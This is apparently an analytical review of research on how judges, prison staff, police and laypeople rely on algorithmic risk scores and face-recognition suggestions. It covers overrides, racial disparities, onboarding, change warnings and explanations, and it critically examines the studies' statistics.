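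People also predicted an arrest for 59 per cent of the offenders, while the tool predicted one for 30 per cent. They still predicted an arrest in about a quarter of the cases where they put the chance below 50 per cent. That cost them money, because half the bonus depended on correct yes-or-no answers. The screen showed only the tool's probability, so participants had to work out for themselves that "40 per cent" meant the tool was predicting no arrest, and many apparently read it as a warning.

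About 900 of the 1,438 people who started the survey failed a check on whether they were reading the descriptions and could not continue. Those who remained spent a median of only 10 seconds on each case. Their final answers were right less than 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 66 per cent for the tool.

### Laypeople and prison professionals on the same cases

Few experiments include people who use a risk tool for a living. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) includes some, recruited through the Catalan Justice Department, which runs RisCanvi. The study compared 541 online workers living in Catalonia with 68 people who had relevant training. Twenty-five of the 68 were students or practitioners of data science. The other 43 knew the prison system or had studied criminology, and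 39 of them were working professionals.

All participants judged the same 11 profiles, which the researchers had built from real prison records, after three practice cases with known outcomes. Control groups of online workers saw no algorithmic estimate. Everyone else gave their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and could then revise theirs. The algorithm was a statistical model that Portela and colleagues had fitted to RisCanvi's items, with an AUC of 0.76. The version of RisCanvi in use had an AUC of 0.72 and applied whole-number weights that experts had set by hand. For that reason, it might not count as an AI system under the AI Act, although it is one of Europe's best-known risk tools.

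The 68 trained participants ranked the cases somewhat better than most of the online workers, and their average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71 after they saw the algorithm's answer. In the second round of the online experiment, AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.67 for people who saw the answer as a percentage, and from 0.61 to 0.62 for those who saw it as a score out of ten.

These differences are small for such a short test. Only three of the 11 people in the profiles had reoffended, so each participant's AUC is calculated from 24 comparisons between someone who reoffended and someone who didn't. A rise from 0.64 to 0.71 means getting fewer than two more of the 24 right. The control group in the second round, 17 online workers who never saw the algorithm, scored 0.65, higher than the trained participants did before they saw it.

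Prison experience cannot explain the trained participants' advantage either. Data scientists started at about the same level as the specialists in crime and prisons, and the last 14 professionals to take part started lower than the rest. Portela and colleagues conclude that laypeople are a poor substitute for professionals in such tests. Testing professionals is a sensible precaution, but the study's accuracy figures support this conclusion only weakly.

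The groups differed more in how often they revised their estimates after seeing the algorithm's prediction. The specialists in crime and prisons revised 37 per cent of their estimates, online workers about 26 per cent and data scientists 13 per cent. The people who knew the subject best therefore revised most often, whereas several of the studies discussed earlier suggest that experience makes people rely on advice less. Some of the professionals believed, despite instructions to the contrary, that they were using the RisCanvi they knew from work, so trust built up over years may have carried over to a new algorithm.

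Portela and colleagues then discussed the results with 13 of the trained participants, six of whom worked with the Justice Department. The data scientists said that when the algorithm disagreed with them, they moved their estimate halfway towards the algorithm's. The professionals sometimes did so too, but kept their own estimate when they felt sure of it.

The two groups also disagreed about what counts as a high risk. The professionals regarded any risk above 30 per cent as high, while some of the data scientists didn't consider even 50 per cent high. Both views can be reasonable, because the right cut-off depends on how bad you think each kind of error is. A cut-off of 30 per cent makes sense if you think missing a future offender is about 2.3 times as bad as raising a false alarm (0.7 / 0.3), and 50 per cent makes sense if you think the two are equally bad. So two psychologists who both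 accept a score of 40 per cent could still recommend opposite decisions if they use different cut-offs.

### What judges did when the scores arrived

Fogliato and colleagues also knew how judges had sentenced the people in their data, and those sentences reflected much besides risk. Judges had imprisoned 68 per cent of those charged with serious drug offences and 21 per cent of those charged with minor ones, although the two groups had almost the same rate of new arrests (47 and 45 per cent). Each step up the state's scale of offence seriousness raised the odds of prison by 63 per cent, but raised the odds that a participant would predict a new arrest by only 5 per cent. A score that completely persuaded a judge about the risk might therefore leave many of her sentences unchanged.

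The simplest way to study a risk tool's effect in real courts is to compare decisions before and after its introduction. Stevenson's 2018 study did this in Kentucky and found that judges changed their practice when the tool was introduced, then drifted back towards their old habits. Fogliato and colleagues list it among several studies which argued that risk tools did not substantially improve judges' decisions.

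A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. Suppose a state introduces a score in the same month as a law requiring judges to release people charged with minor drug offences, and jailing falls from 40 to 32 per cent. The score might account for all of the fall or none of it. If jailing also fell by 6 percentage points in courts that received the law but not the score, a researcher could attribute the remaining 2 points to the score, provided that jailing would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both sets of courts. Fogliato and colleagues point out that in the studies with better results, the tool often arrived as part of a wider reform.

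Judges in Kentucky changed their practice at first but later drifted back to their old habits. An experiment that ended after the first month would have measured only the initial change.

According to Green and Chen, who summarise several evaluations from elsewhere in the United States, judges have been especially likely to override recommendations to release defendants, so courts have jailed many more people than the reformers expected. In Green and Chen's own experiment with online workers, the score slightly reduced jailing. This difference may be because judges could be publicly blamed if someone they release commits a crime, while the online workers faced no such risk.

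Judges may also reject a tool for reasons that have little to do with any single case. Green and Chen cite interviews and observation in courts which found that judges often resist risk tools because they dislike the idea of software replacing or monitoring them. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) studies such resistance to a tool for predicting reoffending. Citing Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, Portela and colleagues make the related point that a decision-maker's circumstances can give her reasons not to follow a recommendation. An online worker who will never use the tool again has no such reasons, so experiments are likely to understate this kind of underreliance.

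### What an override rate leaves out

Agencies in Europe could count how often their staff change a tool's result. In Catalonia, professionals fill in RisCanvi's 43 items from a prisoner's record and from interviews, usually every six months. The software computes the prisoner's risk of violent reoffending, violence in prison, self-harm and breaking the terms of a permit. A team then decides, with the items and the result in front of it. Spanish police can likewise change the risk level set by VioGén, the system for cases of gender violence. A low rate of changes would not by itself show that staff follow the software blindly.

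Staff who rarely override the software may simply agree with it, so the override rate alone does not show how much they rely on it. Suppose a psychologist, working alone, would put 95 of 100 prisoners in the same risk band as the software. If she ignored the software, she would still depart from it five times, so an override rate of 5 per cent would reflect no reliance at all. If a colleague's own judgement would have differed from the software in 30 cases, the same rate would mean that she had deferred to it in 25 of them.

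Lack of time and fear of blame can also produce a low rate of changed ratings. If changing a rating takes half an hour of written reasons and accepting it takes one click, a psychologist with a full caseload may accept a rating she thinks is slightly wrong. She may also accept a high rating because she would have to explain herself if she lowered it and the man she assessed then hurt somebody. Neither is automation bias, since she has examined the case and reached her own view.

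The professionals whom Portela and colleagues interviewed said that, when filling in the items, they sometimes offset a high value on one item with a lower value on another so that the final score matched what they thought right for that prisoner. The team can then accept the score unchanged, and the file shows perfect agreement between the professionals and the software. An override rate would not capture these adjustments.

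Recorded overrides could greatly understate how often staff depart from the tool. If staff openly changed 50 of 1,000 ratings and had steered another 100 in advance, the recorded override rate would be 5 per cent and the true rate 15 per cent. An auditor might warn the prison service that its staff were too obedient, when the more urgent problem was that its files on prisoners were no longer accurate. A discussion group of six people cannot show how common this steering is. One participant added that some colleagues code the items more punitively and others with more thought for rehabilitation.

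Steering also makes the tool harder to assess. A test of RisCanvi on old files measures the software together with the judgement that staff applied when they adjusted the items. A new model trained on those files would learn from the adjusted values, and it might do worse if managers later stopped the practice, even though the records would then be more accurate.

The professionals had understandable reasons for adjusting items. Each item allows only "yes", "maybe" or "no", which they found too crude to describe a real person. The psychologists among them also feared that a judge might set aside their report in favour of the score. For a psychologist with that fear, adjusting an item is safer than openly disagreeing with the score, because the judge never sees a conflict between the score and the report. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a system, but that ability is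 less useful to psychologists who expect the court to trust the score over their report.

Even an open and deliberate override does not necessarily mean that the psychologist or the algorithm made a mistake. When Portela and colleagues fitted their model, they found that several algorithms were about equally accurate. Such models can still give the same person different scores. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines this problem in RisCanvi. A psychologist who lowers a rating from high to medium may be choosing the rating that another model of similar accuracy would have given.

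A prison service could learn much more from a sample of cases in which staff record their own rating before they see the computed one. It could then count how often the two ratings differed, and how often staff accepted the computed rating when it differed from their own. To detect steering, it could have a second person fill in the items for some prisoners without knowing the first person's answers. The professionals in the discussion groups wanted colleagues to check how they coded the items.

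### Experiment and practice side by side

| | Experiments | Courts and prisons |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | Mostly online workers, with 39 working professionals in Portela and colleagues' study | Judges, and teams of prison staff |
| **Stakes** | A few dollars or pounds | Somebody's liberty, other people's safety and the official's reputation |
| **Feedback** | Outcomes for up to 14 practice cases in Fogliato's and Portela's studies, then none | Late, and missing for people who stayed locked up |
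| **Size of influence** | Estimates moved 37 per cent of the way to the score, but only 10 per cent of yes-or-no answers changed (Fogliato) | Practice shifted in Kentucky; elsewhere, judges overrode many recommendations to release |
| **Persistence** | Seldom tested beyond a single session | The shift in Kentucky faded |

In both experiments and practice, people who depart from a reasonably accurate tool usually become less accurate. Fogliato's participants ended up less accurate than the score they had been shown, and most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the tool when they overrode it. The agreement is more convincing because the two studies have different weaknesses. Fogliato's participants were hurried and had only a few dollars at stake. The judges were professionals deciding real cases, but the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would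 have behaved if released.

The gap between estimates and decisions also seems to recur. In Green and Chen's experiment, scores improved participants' estimates but not their decisions about loans, and several studies of real courts found no substantial improvement in judges' decisions. But court records don't contain the judge's own estimate of the risk, so researchers can't tell from them whether a judge ignored the score or believed it but cared more about the gravity of the crime.

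The direction of the change did not carry over from the experiment to the courts. In the experiment, the score made people slightly more lenient overall, while many real judges resisted its advice to release. A forecast of how many people a court would jail, based on the experiment, would therefore have been too low. There is no comparable evidence from practice yet for Portela's finding that prison specialists revised more often than laypeople, which comes from an experiment and rests on a few dozen people.

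### A trial in a European prison service

A randomised trial could answer much of what remains unknown. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains how to analyse one, using the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that American courts use before trial. The official sees the score only in randomly chosen cases. Any systematic difference between decisions made with and without the score must then come from the score, because a new law or a change in judges' attitudes would affect both groups alike. The same data can also help researchers assess the recommendations based on the score and work out when an official should follow them.

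In a prison service, the trial might have three arms. Some teams would decide on leave without a computed score, some would see the score from the start, and some would see it only after recording their own rating. Comparing the last two arms would show whether the order affects professionals, about whom Fogliato's experiment provides no evidence. All teams would have to complete the items before the software computed a score, and the system would then lock their answers so that nobody could change one after seeing its effect on the score. Experienced staff could still guess which answers would produce a high rating, so a second coder would have to check a sample.

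Researchers should randomly choose which teams see risk scores, rather than choosing prisoner by prisoner. A psychologist who saw scores for half of her cases would soon learn how the software tends to score prisoners, and would apply that knowledge to the other half. Because colleagues make similar decisions, though, a thousand decisions by ten teams give a researcher less information than a thousand by separate people.

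Even without that complication, the trial would need many cases. If teams without a score granted leave in 40 per cent of cases, detecting a change of 5 percentage points with 80 per cent probability would take about 1,500 cases in each arm. An effect on violence would be much harder to detect. If 5 per cent of people reoffended violently, as in Catalonia, detecting a fall to 4 per cent would take about 6,700 people in each arm. A single region might therefore be able to find out whether RisCanvi changes its staff's decisions, but it would probably have to run a joint trial with other countries to find out whether those changes reduce violent reoffending.

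Researchers would have to count violence among all the prisoners in each arm, including those who never got leave. Comparing only the men who went out would mislead, because the score could lead teams to choose different men. The trial would also have to run through several of the six-monthly assessments. If the Kentucky pattern holds in Europe, the effect would be largest at the first assessment, and a prison service that ended the trial there would adopt the tool for a benefit that would soon disappear.

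## Whether people follow advice equally for different groups

If a score made decisions harsher for one group of prisoners and milder for another, a trial that compares average decisions with and without the score could miss both changes, because they might cancel out. The score can have these opposite effects even when the software treats both groups alike, because staff may accept its advice more readily for one group than for the other.

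In an invented example, a tool gives identical scores to two groups of 1,000 prisoners, A and B. In each group it rates 300 men as high risk, of whom 120 would reoffend, and 700 as low risk, of whom 80 would. Staff lower 30 per cent of the high ratings in group A but 10 per cent in group B. They choose which ratings to lower no better than chance, and they never raise a low one.

| Invented figures | Tool alone, either group | Group A after overrides | Group B after overrides |
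|---|---|---|---|
| Men rated high | 300 | 210 | 270 |
| Rated high, would not reoffend (out of 800) | 180 | 126 | 162 |
| Rated low, would reoffend (out of 200) | 80 | 116 | 92 |
| Correct ratings | 740 | 758 | 746 |

A man who would not reoffend has a 16 per cent chance of getting a high final rating if he belongs to group A and a 20 per cent chance if he belongs to group B. An auditor who tested only the software would find no difference between the groups. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the final ratings would find 76 and 75 per cent, and would probably see no problem.

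The staff in this example could have read every file with the same care and still have given one group the benefit of the doubt more often, so automation bias need not be involved.

### An experiment with defendants' race in the profile

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) looked for differences in how people followed a risk tool's advice about different groups. The participants were 554 Americans recruited as online workers, not as judges or other officials. Each read 25 short profiles of people whom American courts had released before trial, and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. The profiles gave the defendant's race and gender, which the tool did not use. Some workers also saw the tool's estimate.

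Both sets of workers judged the same 500 defendants, so the researchers could measure how far the score moved the average estimate for each one. If *c* is the average estimate without the score, *t* the average with it and *r* the score itself, its influence is

(*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*).

When the score was lower than a worker's unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The workers were therefore more willing to raise their estimates of risk for Black defendants than for white ones, but about equally willing to lower them for either group.

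Green and Chen describe the influence of higher scores as 26 per cent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones, which is correct but makes the difference sound larger than it was. Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, and that difference of about one point could be due to chance. The difference looks more certain when the researchers count every prediction separately, but many predictions concern the same defendants, so they are not independent evidence.

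The workers went above the score they saw for 30 per cent of Black defendants and 22 per cent of white ones, and below it for 29 and 37 per cent respectively. Race itself did not explain these differences from the score. Workers tended to go above it for younger people, people accused of violence, and people with more arrests, convictions or missed court dates. The tool had already accounted for these factors, so the workers were in effect counting them twice. This disadvantaged Black defendants more because they had longer records on average in the data.

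A prison psychologist could make the same mistake without considering a prisoner's origins. If she sees a medium rating beside a long list of convictions and raises it to high, she may be counting convictions twice, once through the rating and once through her own adjustment. This would most disadvantage the group with the longest records, which may be one that police have watched more closely.

Workers who saw the score raised fewer false alarms about both groups than workers who did not, so the experiment does not show that Black defendants would have done better without the tool. For each group, seeing the score moved the false alarm rate about 39 per cent of the way from the unaided workers' rate to the tool's own. Workers who saw the score still raised false alarms about twice as often for Black defendants (18 per cent, against 9), but unaided workers and the tool itself also had higher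 false alarm rates for Black defendants.

Green and Chen also asked the workers how fair the tool was. Their answers were unrelated to the difference between the tool's false alarm rates for the Black and white defendants they had seen. About 70 per cent of released defendants in the data had kept to the terms of their release, and the tool wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of these people, so a worker who reviewed 25 profiles would have seen about two false alarms. That is too few to compare how the tool treats two groups, and the psychologist may learn of even fewer.

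### Kentucky's bail judges

The best evidence from real decisions comes from Kentucky, which in 2011 became one of the first American states to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial (The Intercept, 2020). *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the scheme. Twelve yes-or-no questions produced a score from 0 to 24, but judges were told only whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail, and made no recommendation about high-risk defendants.

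*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared decisions in 142,089 cases before and after the law, using high-risk defendants to account for other changes over time. The law raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, judges treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, although everyone in the comparison had received the same lenient recommendation.

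Most of the racial difference came from judges responding differently to the law. When Albright accounted for this, the difference shrank by 75 per cent, and what remained could have been due to chance. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 per cent of defendants are Black, while in a few, more than 30 per cent are. Judges with more Black defendants changed their practice less, for defendants of either race. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the research instead reads as if judges followed the recommendation for white defendants and ignored it for similar Black ones.

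In an invented example, a rural judge has 95 white defendants and 5 Black ones, and follows the lenient recommendation for 60 per cent of each group. A city judge has 60 white defendants and 40 Black ones, and follows it for 40 per cent of each group. Together they follow it for 81 of 155 white defendants (52 per cent) and 19 of 45 Black defendants (42 per cent). Neither judge treats anybody differently because of race, but Black defendants are still less likely overall to benefit from the recommendation.

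The remedy depends on the cause. Training the city judge to notice racial bias would not help, because she applies one standard to everybody. A police force or prison service might find a similar pattern if staff in some offices trusted the software more than staff in others, and most people from one minority passed through the same few offices. It would then have to compare offices as well as individual staff.

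Albright suggests that a recommendation protects a judge from blame by shifting part of the responsibility for a bad outcome to the legislature. Elected judges, she adds, may feel less protected in racially mixed places. Her data fit this idea but do not test it directly. Judges with more Black defendants also tended to work in less rural counties, and once Albright accounted for this, the link between having more Black defendants and how a judge responded to recommendations was no longer statistically clear.

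The 17.5 and 9.4 points may include the effect of seeing the risk level as well as the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the level, which some had apparently not been doing. A revised version of the paper, Albright (2025), allows for this and puts the effect of the recommendation at 30 to 40 per cent, instead of 50, for defendants near the cut-off. Its abstract and outline no longer include the racial comparison, which makes the 2024 figures a less settled basis for any argument about race, though the omission is not a retraction.

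### Advice that fits a stereotype

Neither of these studies shows directly that people accept advice because it confirms what they already believe about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this with predictions of teachers' performance. Participants received a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and were told that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. In the first study, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

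In the second study, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from software or a person again made no clear difference. Removing the software would therefore not remove the problem, since participants would be just as ready to believe a colleague's warning about the same teacher. The result does not by itself show that civil servants judge real people in this way.

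There is related evidence from professionals about wealth. The 340 judges mentioned earlier were harsher on a poor defendant, and more lenient on a well-off one, when they saw a risk assessment. According to the abstract reproduced by Palo Alto University, this held after the researchers allowed for the judge's sex, race, politics and jurisdiction. They suggest that a focus on risk changes how judges view poverty, which can make a defendant seem less to blame for a crime but also more likely to reoffend.

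The inequality here arises differently from the one in the teacher study. The assessment may have led judges to focus on a question where poverty counts against the defendant, even if they didn't believe the assessment more readily when the defendant was poor. A prison service that compared only how often staff accepted the ratings of rich and poor prisoners might therefore miss the effect.

### Faces from other groups

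A simpler reason to expect unequal results in face recognition is that people are generally worse at telling apart strangers from ethnic groups they have had less contact with, which psychologists call the other-race effect. A detective may be equally careful with every candidate and still find some groups' faces harder to compare.

An invented example, using the measures from Howard and colleagues, helps show what this could do. Suppose a reviewer's ability to tell matching pairs of faces from non-matching ones (*d*′) is 1.3 for a familiar group and 0.8 for an unfamiliar one. Suppose too that the software's answer shifts her threshold for saying "same" equally for both groups, and by as much as it did for Howard's volunteers.

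| Share of false matches she accepts (invented) | Familiar group | Unfamiliar group |
|---|---|---|
| The software says "different" | 18% | 25% |
| The software says "same" | 24% | 33% |

The software influences her almost equally in the two groups, by 6 and 8 percentage points. But when it wrongly reports a match, she accepts a third of the errors about the unfamiliar group and a quarter of those about the familiar one. Most of this gap comes from the difference in how well she recognizes faces from the two groups, and would exist without the software's advice.

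The real difference may be larger, because the software probably doesn't influence reviewers equally for both groups. In Estévez Almenzar's experiments, misleading advice harmed decisions much more on hard face pairs than on easy ones. If faces from an unfamiliar group are harder to compare, a reviewer may rely on the software more for that group, where she is also least able to correct its mistakes.

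A visible difference in ethnic appearance helped Estévez Almenzar's participants to reject false matches. A search also usually removes this cue, because the strangers at the top of a candidate list tend to share the apparent ethnicity of the person in the image. The detective then has to rely on finer details that she may be poor at reading.

The AI Act requires two people to confirm an identification, but this helps less if both find the same faces difficult. Pairing reviewers who are familiar with different groups seems an inexpensive way to reduce this problem. A police force should first test each reviewer on pairs of faces from the groups she will see in her work, since ethnic background is only a rough guide to individual skill.

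### Whether discretion adds bias or corrects it

This evidence can support both critics and defenders of human discretion. In *‘Just like I thought’*, a study by Selten and colleagues, Dutch police officers followed a realistic mock system for predictive policing when it agreed with them. This could keep officers from acting on some faulty advice, but it also limits how far a fair system could correct their prejudices.

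The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary reports that judges in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score, but that in other contexts people have used their discretion to correct for an algorithm's bias. The Virginia result alone does not show that the score did harm, because the judges might have sentenced just as unequally, or more so, before they had it. The Kentucky study is stronger on this point because it includes decisions from before the law.

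Unequal override rates cannot show whether staff treated the groups fairly either. In the example at the start of this section, staff lowered a share of group A's high ratings three times as large as the other group's, which was unfair because the tool was equally accurate for both groups. If the tool had overestimated the risk from group A, the same overrides might have been a sensible correction.

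A more informative test would compare people who would behave the same way. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* defines discrimination as a difference in a judge's release rates between white and Black defendants with identical potential for misconduct. A researcher could calculate a gap of this kind for the tool's recommendations and again for the final decisions. In the invented example, the gap in high ratings among men who would not reoffend is zero for the tool and 4.5 percentage points after the overrides, so staff created it. If the gap had been 10 points for the tool and 3 after the overrides, staff would have removed most of it.

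Data on overrides can't determine which kind of equality a court should prefer. Green and Chen note that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate it did white defendants. A judge who discounts its high scores for Black defendants could bring those rates closer together. But if recorded reoffending is more common in one group, an imperfect tool generally can't have both equal error rates and scores that mean the same for everyone. The judge would then be making different decisions for people with the same estimated risk.

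Data could settle the factual part of the dispute. For each group, a prison service would need the computed rating, the final rating, who made the decision and what happened afterwards. It would also need some decisions made without the tool, to check whether staff were already treating groups unequally. As in the bail studies, the outcome data would be the least reliable, because they are missing for people who stayed in prison and depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest.

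Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties with an experiment. They could give professionals files that differ only in the prisoner's apparent origin, with advice that is right for some files and wrong for others, and compare how often the professionals follow wrong advice and reject right advice about each group. A professional who accepts both favourable and unfavourable advice more often for one group relies on the tool more for that group. One who accepts only unfavourable advice more often is probably following a stereotype.

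Differences in how often someone overrides ratings for different groups are hard to detect in one person's work. A researcher would need about 290 high ratings from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference between override rates of 20 and 30 per cent. A psychologist who saw 20 such ratings a year for prisoners from a minority would need more than 14 years to collect that many, so she cannot be expected to notice the pattern in her own decisions. Her employer could find it much sooner by combining the records of all its staff, but only if those records show each prisoner's group.

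## Whether training, warnings and interface design improve reliance

An employer's records may show that its staff follow bad advice too often, but they don't show how to change that. A police force or prison service could train its staff, warn them about the software's faults, change what appears on the screen or have a second person check each decision. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but mainly on laypeople and often on tasks that have little to do with arrests or prison leave.

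### Practice with the software

The sixth chapter of Estévez Almenzar's thesis is about onboarding, a short phase in which people compare their own answers with the software's before they start working with it. In her earlier experiments, people who found a task hard or unfamiliar often could not tell good software from bad. She wanted to know whether onboarding would help them tell the difference.

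She recruited 480 people online, half for faces and half for prisoners' profiles, and the experiment had three steps:

1. Participants judged ten pairs of faces or five profiles without help.
2. They saw a table with their own answers in one column and the software's in another. Half of them also saw a column with the correct answers.
3. They went on to the main test of 30 pairs or 15 profiles, which worked as in the earlier experiments.

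The software was again right 95, 50 or 5 per cent of the time. Each combination of conditions had 20 participants. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the suggestions, for the most and least accurate software. The figures for people without onboarding come from the earlier experiments.

| | No onboarding | Onboarding without correct answers | Onboarding with correct answers |
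|---|---|---|---|
| Hard face pairs, accurate software | 58 → 65 | 59 → 66 | 62 → 76 |
| Hard face pairs, misleading software | 53 → 39 | 59 → 47 | 53 → 49 |
| Easy face pairs, accurate software | 70 → 80 | 85 → 89 | 78 → 82 |
| Easy face pairs, misleading software | 64 → 61 | 69 → 56 | 74 → 72 |
| Hard profiles, accurate software | 69 → 73 | 72 → 82 | 67 → 73 |
| Hard profiles, misleading software | 54 → 39 | 39 → 26 | 43 → 35 |
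| Easy profiles, accurate software | 83 → 88 | 89 → 92 | 93 → 92 |
| Easy profiles, misleading software | 71 → 58 | 64 → 53 | 75 → 64 |

On hard face pairs, onboarding clearly helped only when participants saw the correct answers. The gain from accurate software then rose from 7 to 14 points, and the loss from misleading software fell from about 15 points (14 in one chapter of the thesis, 16 in another) to 4. These participants' first answers were about as accurate as those of people without onboarding, so onboarding seems to have improved how they used the advice rather than how well they matched faces.

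Onboarding could do harm when it didn't show participants the correct answers. On easy face pairs, the loss from misleading software grew from 3 points to 13. These participants had seen that the software often disagreed with them, but not which answer was right, and some may have concluded that they were the ones making mistakes. Estévez Almenzar warns that this kind of onboarding can make poor software seem credible.

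In the reoffending task, onboarding had no significant overall effect on how much the suggestions changed accuracy. On hard profiles with misleading software, people who had seen the correct answers finished with 35 per cent correct, compared with 39 per cent for people without onboarding. The software reduced their accuracy by less (8 points rather than 15), but their first answers were worse.

On easy profiles, onboarding changed people's opinions more than their decisions. Participants with onboarding rated the accurate software as clearly more useful than the misleading software, while those without it did not. They still lost 11 points when using the misleading software, compared with 13 for participants without onboarding. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers can understand a system's limits, but these participants apparently recognised that the software was poor and still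 followed it.

With 20 people in each group, chance could produce a difference of about 6 points between two groups' changes on faces, and about 7 on profiles. The improvement with misleading software on hard faces is well outside that range, but the improvement with accurate software is only just outside it. Comparing participants with people from an earlier experiment is also weaker evidence than comparing groups recruited together. Comparing participants who did and did not see the correct answers avoids that problem, and the results still favour showing them. With misleading software, people who saw the answers lost 4 points on hard faces and 2 on easy ones, compared with 12 and 13 for people who did not see them.

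The thesis also reports a significance test in which onboarding changed the software's effect on face comparisons, but this test seems to contain an error. It gives the same figure for the effect of difficulty and for difficulty combined with onboarding, and each is half the corresponding figure from the earlier experiment. This would happen if the analysis had used the same onboarding results for easy and hard pairs. The averages still suggest that onboarding with correct answers helps on hard faces, but the test should be rerun.

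If onboarding works best with correct answers, it will be easier to provide for face recognition than for reoffending. A police force can collect photographs of people whose identity it knows and show its detectives the answers on the same day. For reoffending, where outcomes take years, Estévez Almenzar suggests using old cases. A prison service would have to choose these cases deliberately. If 5 per cent of released prisoners reoffend violently, five random files have a 77 per cent chance of including no violent reoffender, and staff would then not learn whether the tool recognises one. The service would also have to tell staff that it had picked the cases, or they might overestimate how common violent reoffending is.

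Ten practice cases can show a detective that software is nearly always wrong, but they probably won't reveal the rare mistakes of good software. A system that errs once in 100 cases has a 90 per cent chance of getting all ten right, and the detective might then conclude that she needn't check it. Her force could instead show her false matches that the system has made and tell her how rare they are. Estévez Almenzar did not test this kind of training.

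### Warnings that the software has changed

Software that was accurate during training can get worse later. In another experiment in her fifth chapter, Estévez Almenzar gave some participants software that was 95 per cent accurate for the first third of the cases, 50 per cent for the next third and 5 per cent for the last. Other participants had software that improved in the same steps or failed only in the middle third. She told half of all participants at the start that they would work with machines A, B and C, and they saw a notice whenever the machine changed. She did not tell them whether the new machine was better or worse.

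When people used the deteriorating software, accuracy on easy face pairs fell from 71 to 67 per cent without notices and from 70 to 69 per cent with them. Estévez Almenzar thinks people who had seen the software do well kept following it after it became unreliable. She concludes that a simple notice can reduce this risk.

Groups of 20 are too small to support that conclusion. The notices made a difference of 3 points, and the thesis reports no significance test. If results varied as much as they did with software of constant accuracy, chance could produce a difference of about 5 points. A study would need roughly 135 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point effect.

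The rest of the experiment provides little evidence that the notices helped. It allows 12 comparisons between people with and without notices, covering two tasks, two levels of difficulty and three kinds of changing software. The change in accuracy was better with notices in six comparisons, worse in five and the same in one.

There is one sign that the notices affected behaviour. On easy faces, people without notices moved towards the deteriorating software's suggestions in 22 per cent of their answers, compared with 11 per cent for people with notices. Those with notices may simply have become more cautious about all the software's advice, including the good advice in the first third.

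A notice also depends on the police force knowing about the change. The force knows when its supplier installs a new version and can easily tell its detectives, but it may not know that pictures from a new type of camera have made the existing version less accurate. A general accuracy figure may not help much either, since Kokje and colleagues found little evidence that people adjusted their reliance in response to one.

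### Explanations

An explanation could help people check a recommendation if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in their maze experiments. The simulated AI proposed one of four exits and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

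The highlighted route reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit on the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because people had to trace each step on the maze themselves. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong exits.

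These explanations worked when they made the mistake easy to see. An equivalent for a false face match is hard to imagine. Software could highlight the parts of two faces that it rated as similar, but two strangers may really have similar noses. A risk tool could list the factors behind a score. This might help the psychologist notice a conviction that belongs to another man, but it would not help her judge whether a correctly calculated score was misleading about this prisoner.

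Explanations might also make people trust a system too much. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues report an experiment from March 2025 in which 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than 15,000 dollars. The researchers had manipulated the AI's input so that its answers were right only half the time. About half of the participants saw which features of each car had influenced the AI's answer.

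People who found the AI's reasoning clearer were more likely to change their answers to match its advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. They also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the result. People who did either of these accepted more wrong advice.

But the researchers could not randomly assign how clear people found the AI, and someone inclined to trust software may both follow it and report that she understands it. They did randomly assign the explanations. People who saw them were slightly more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, but the correlation (0.105) was small enough to be due to chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations do harm, though it is a good reason to test them before use. Like the maze experiments, it involved laypeople and a low-risk task.

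### Answering before seeing the advice

Matschak and colleagues propose, but did not test, a safeguard in which software hides its advice until the user has recorded her own answer. This forces her to think about the case first.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*Not All Trust is the Same*, 2026) did test it, with 298 people recruited online. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. They saw the students' exam results and family background, along with predictions from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of the 15. About half saw each prediction immediately, while the others had to answer first and could then change their answer.

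People who answered first accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions. Someone who would otherwise have accepted half of them would accept about 61 per cent (an odds ratio of about 1.6). Spillner and colleagues found this surprising, and suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to advice about it. Those who answered first also took longer to complete the study, averaging 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8.

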